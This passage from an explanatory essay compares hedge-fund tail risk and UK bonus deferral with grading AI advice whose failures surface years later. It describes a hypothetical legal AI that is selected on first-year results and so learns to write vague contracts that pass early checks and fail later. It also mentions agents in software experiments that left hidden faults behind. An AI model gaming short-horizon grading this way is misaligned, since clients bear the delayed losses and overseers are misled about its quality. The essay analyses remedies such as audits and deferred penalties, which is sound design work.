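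Foster and Young proved that no payment scheme based only on a fund's returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. They concluded that postponing bonuses and clawing them back won't stop unskilled managers from imitating skilled ones unless investors can also see what the managers buy and sell.

Lo (2001) illustrated the danger in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* with an invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners. The fund sold put options, which pay the buyer if the stock market falls far enough. Econbrowser, an economics blog, reports that this strategy would have turned $100 million into $2.7 billion between 1992 and 1999 without a losing year. Holding ordinary shares would have produced $367 million.

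Real funds may have a similar pattern. Jurek and Stafford (2013) found in *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments* that simply selling put options on a stock index could closely match the risks and pre-fee returns of broad hedge fund indices. Good returns alone are therefore weak evidence of skill, though this doesn't prove that the managers were deceiving anyone.

*Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) presents a model in which even skilled fund managers, who could make profitable trades, sometimes prefer trades that lose money on average but make them look more skilled for a while. The best way to look more skilled is to take a hidden risk of a rare, large loss, and impatient managers are more likely to do this. The paper proposes long-term contracts whose payment dates depend on the fund's performance.

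Advice can have the same pattern. Suppose an AI tells small companies to cancel their liability insurance. Each company saves $10,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of facing a $2 million claim. After five years, about 95% of the companies have had no claim and are still happy with the advice, though across all the companies it costs an average of $10,000 a year more than it saves.

A developer with 1,000 such clients could discover the problem in the first year, but only by adding up the money and not just counting satisfied clients. There would be about ten claims, costing $20 million, against savings of $10 million.

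A fund manager usually has only one record, which makes rare risks much harder to measure. Lo calculated that estimating a 5% yearly risk with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 years of data. An AI with 475 clients collects that much data in a year, but only if their risks are independent.

### Waiting longer and paying later

The simplest way to catch failures that surface late is to wait longer before grading the advice. UK bank regulators have had to decide how long to wait, because a banker can earn a large bonus on a deal that goes wrong years later.

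The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) sets out the current rules. They apply to senior managers and other staff whose decisions can seriously affect a bank, with exemptions for some lower earners. The bank must hold back 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest, for at least four years. On a £1 million bonus, that is £468,000. If the bank releases a quarter of that each year, only £117,000 is still at risk during the fourth year.

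That schedule may pay too much of the bonus too soon. The regulator's own analysis found that people discovered 70% of bad outcomes within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. More than a fifth of all bad outcomes therefore surfaced in the fourth year, when most of the bonus had been paid. The true lags may be longer, because an analysis of recent outcomes can't include those nobody has discovered yet.

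The minimum deferral period for some senior managers used to be seven years. The regulators shortened it partly to bring the UK closer to other countries' rules and help banks attract staff. They also point to other protections, such as the expectation that banks freeze payments to anyone under investigation. Clawbacks can reach further back, and *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2019) describes a clawback requirement of seven years.

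People value pay less the longer they have to wait for it. An adviser who values money 10% less for each year of waiting would treat a dollar paid in five years as worth 59 cents today. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) shows that the best time to pay balances this loss in value against the information that arrives in the meantime.

How much pay the client holds back also matters. Suppose the developer of our contract-writing AI earns $1,000 for each contract that survives, partly after one year and partly after five. Ignoring the cost of waiting, its average earnings per contract are

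| Share paid after five years | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $901 | $914 |
| 60% | $901 | $890 |

If the client holds back 40%, the developer still earns more from the vague contracts. The client has to hold back at least 51% to change that.

### Estimating the failures still to come

A grader can sometimes estimate the total failure rate before most of the failures happen. If the average lag is ten years, judging by older contracts of the same kind, then only 1 − e^(−0.1) = 9.5% of the eventual failures should appear in the first year. Dividing the 3.8% seen in that year by 9.5% gives the correct total of 40%.

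The estimate depends heavily on the lag. Someone who assumed a three-year lag would predict a total of only 13%. The estimate also magnifies chance variation. With 1,000 clients, the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 52%, and with 100 clients the interval would be too wide to be useful.

The timing of failures within the window is another clue. In the first six months, 8.6% of version A's contracts fail, and only 1.2% fail in the next six. For version B, the figures are 2.0% and 1.9%. A's failures have almost stopped, while B's have barely slowed. From about the seventh month, B has more new failures than A, though its total stays lower for over two more years.

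So a grader should look at the current rate of failure as well as the total. A steady rate means that many failures may still be to come, but the grader can't tell from it how many. If all of B's contracts were going to fail, after an average of 25 years, the first year would look almost the same.

Even this clue disappears if all the failures come after the window. A contract with a dangerous clause that takes effect in year six will have a perfect record for five years, and no formula can extrapolate the right answer from zero failures.

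### Auditing old advice

An auditor can look for flaws that haven't caused any harm yet. Suppose auditors pick 100 contracts at random from each version, all a year old and still in force, and spot half of the flawed ones. They would find about 19 flawed contracts from version B and probably none from version A. If they also wrongly criticised 5% of the sound contracts, the totals would be about 22 for version B and 5 for version A. The audit would therefore reverse the ranking nearly two years before the failures did.

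These numbers depend on the auditors being able to recognise a flaw, and advice is often hard to grade because its flaws are hard to recognise. But the auditors have some advantages over a client reading the contract on the first day. They can see how the two companies have behaved under it, and they can spend much more time on each contract because they read only a small sample. The software experiments give this some support, since rerunning the earlier tests exposed faults the agents had left behind.

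Random selection matters because an adviser who knew which contracts the auditors would read could write only those carefully. If the auditors check 2% of contracts, the developer can multiply the penalty for each flaw by 50, so the average penalty is the same as if they had checked everything. As in decision markets, the incentives are then right on average, but the individual penalties are very large.

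The client could also require the AI to name the first signs of trouble in advance. For a vague contract, one sign might be an argument about prices at the first annual review. Similarly, a fund could be required to publish the options it has sold, which would reveal on the first day if it was in effect selling insurance.

As with forecasting questions, somebody other than the adviser should choose the warning signs. The signs also need testing against real failures. Otherwise, the developer may train the AI to give advice that prevents arguments at annual reviews but not the disputes that come ten years later.

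### Time limits that start at discovery

Courts have also faced the problem of fixed time limits. In England and Wales, a client normally has six years after suffering a loss to sue an adviser for negligence. A client who learns of the problem late can instead sue within three years of knowing enough to do so, but no more than 15 years after the negligent act.

According to the barristers' chambers Gatehouse Law, the discovery rule was introduced in 1986 after hard cases in which the six-year time limit had run out before people knew they had a claim. Most cases under the rule are against professionals.

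If the period starts when a company signs one of version B's contracts, a strict six-year limit would cover only 45% of the disputes that eventually happen, while a 15-year limit would cover 78%. A grader could copy the discovery rule by keeping every record open and counting a failure whenever someone finds it, up to some distant limit. An adviser would then gain much less from delaying a failure by a few years.

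But the rule gives an adviser a reason to make failures hard to notice. It is also harder to apply than a fixed date, because people can argue about when the client knew enough. Gatehouse Law counts 173 higher-court decisions on the rule. A developer also can't use a grade that stays open for 15 years to decide which version to release this year.

### When the model has been replaced

Deferred pay can influence bankers because they expect to be around to collect it. But a legal AI from 2027 will probably be out of use by 2031, and a bad score then won't change any advice it gave.

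Suppose the developer replaces its model every year and always chooses the version with the fewest first-year failures, so each new model also writes vague contracts. By the time the first model's failures show that it was worse than version A, the third model is already advising clients. If each model writes 1,000 contracts at the start of its year, about 500 of the 5,000 contracts will have failed after five years, and another 1,500 will fail later.

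The consequences therefore have to fall on something that lasts longer than a model, most obviously the developer. When an old decision goes wrong, UK banks can cut a person's other unpaid bonuses, and the Prudential Regulation Authority requires them to consider cutting the pay of more senior managers. Similarly, a developer could pay for an old model's failures out of its current revenue, and the people who approved the model's release could lose part of their bonuses. Some AI companies may not exist in ten years, so clients would be safer if a third party held part of the fee.

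Late failures can't change the old model, but the developer can also use them to improve later ones, by adding them to the training data or correcting the grading rule that rewarded vague contracts. If the developer has kept the clients' old requests, auditors can give them to the current model. If that model still recommends the vague clause, the old disputes are evidence against it too.
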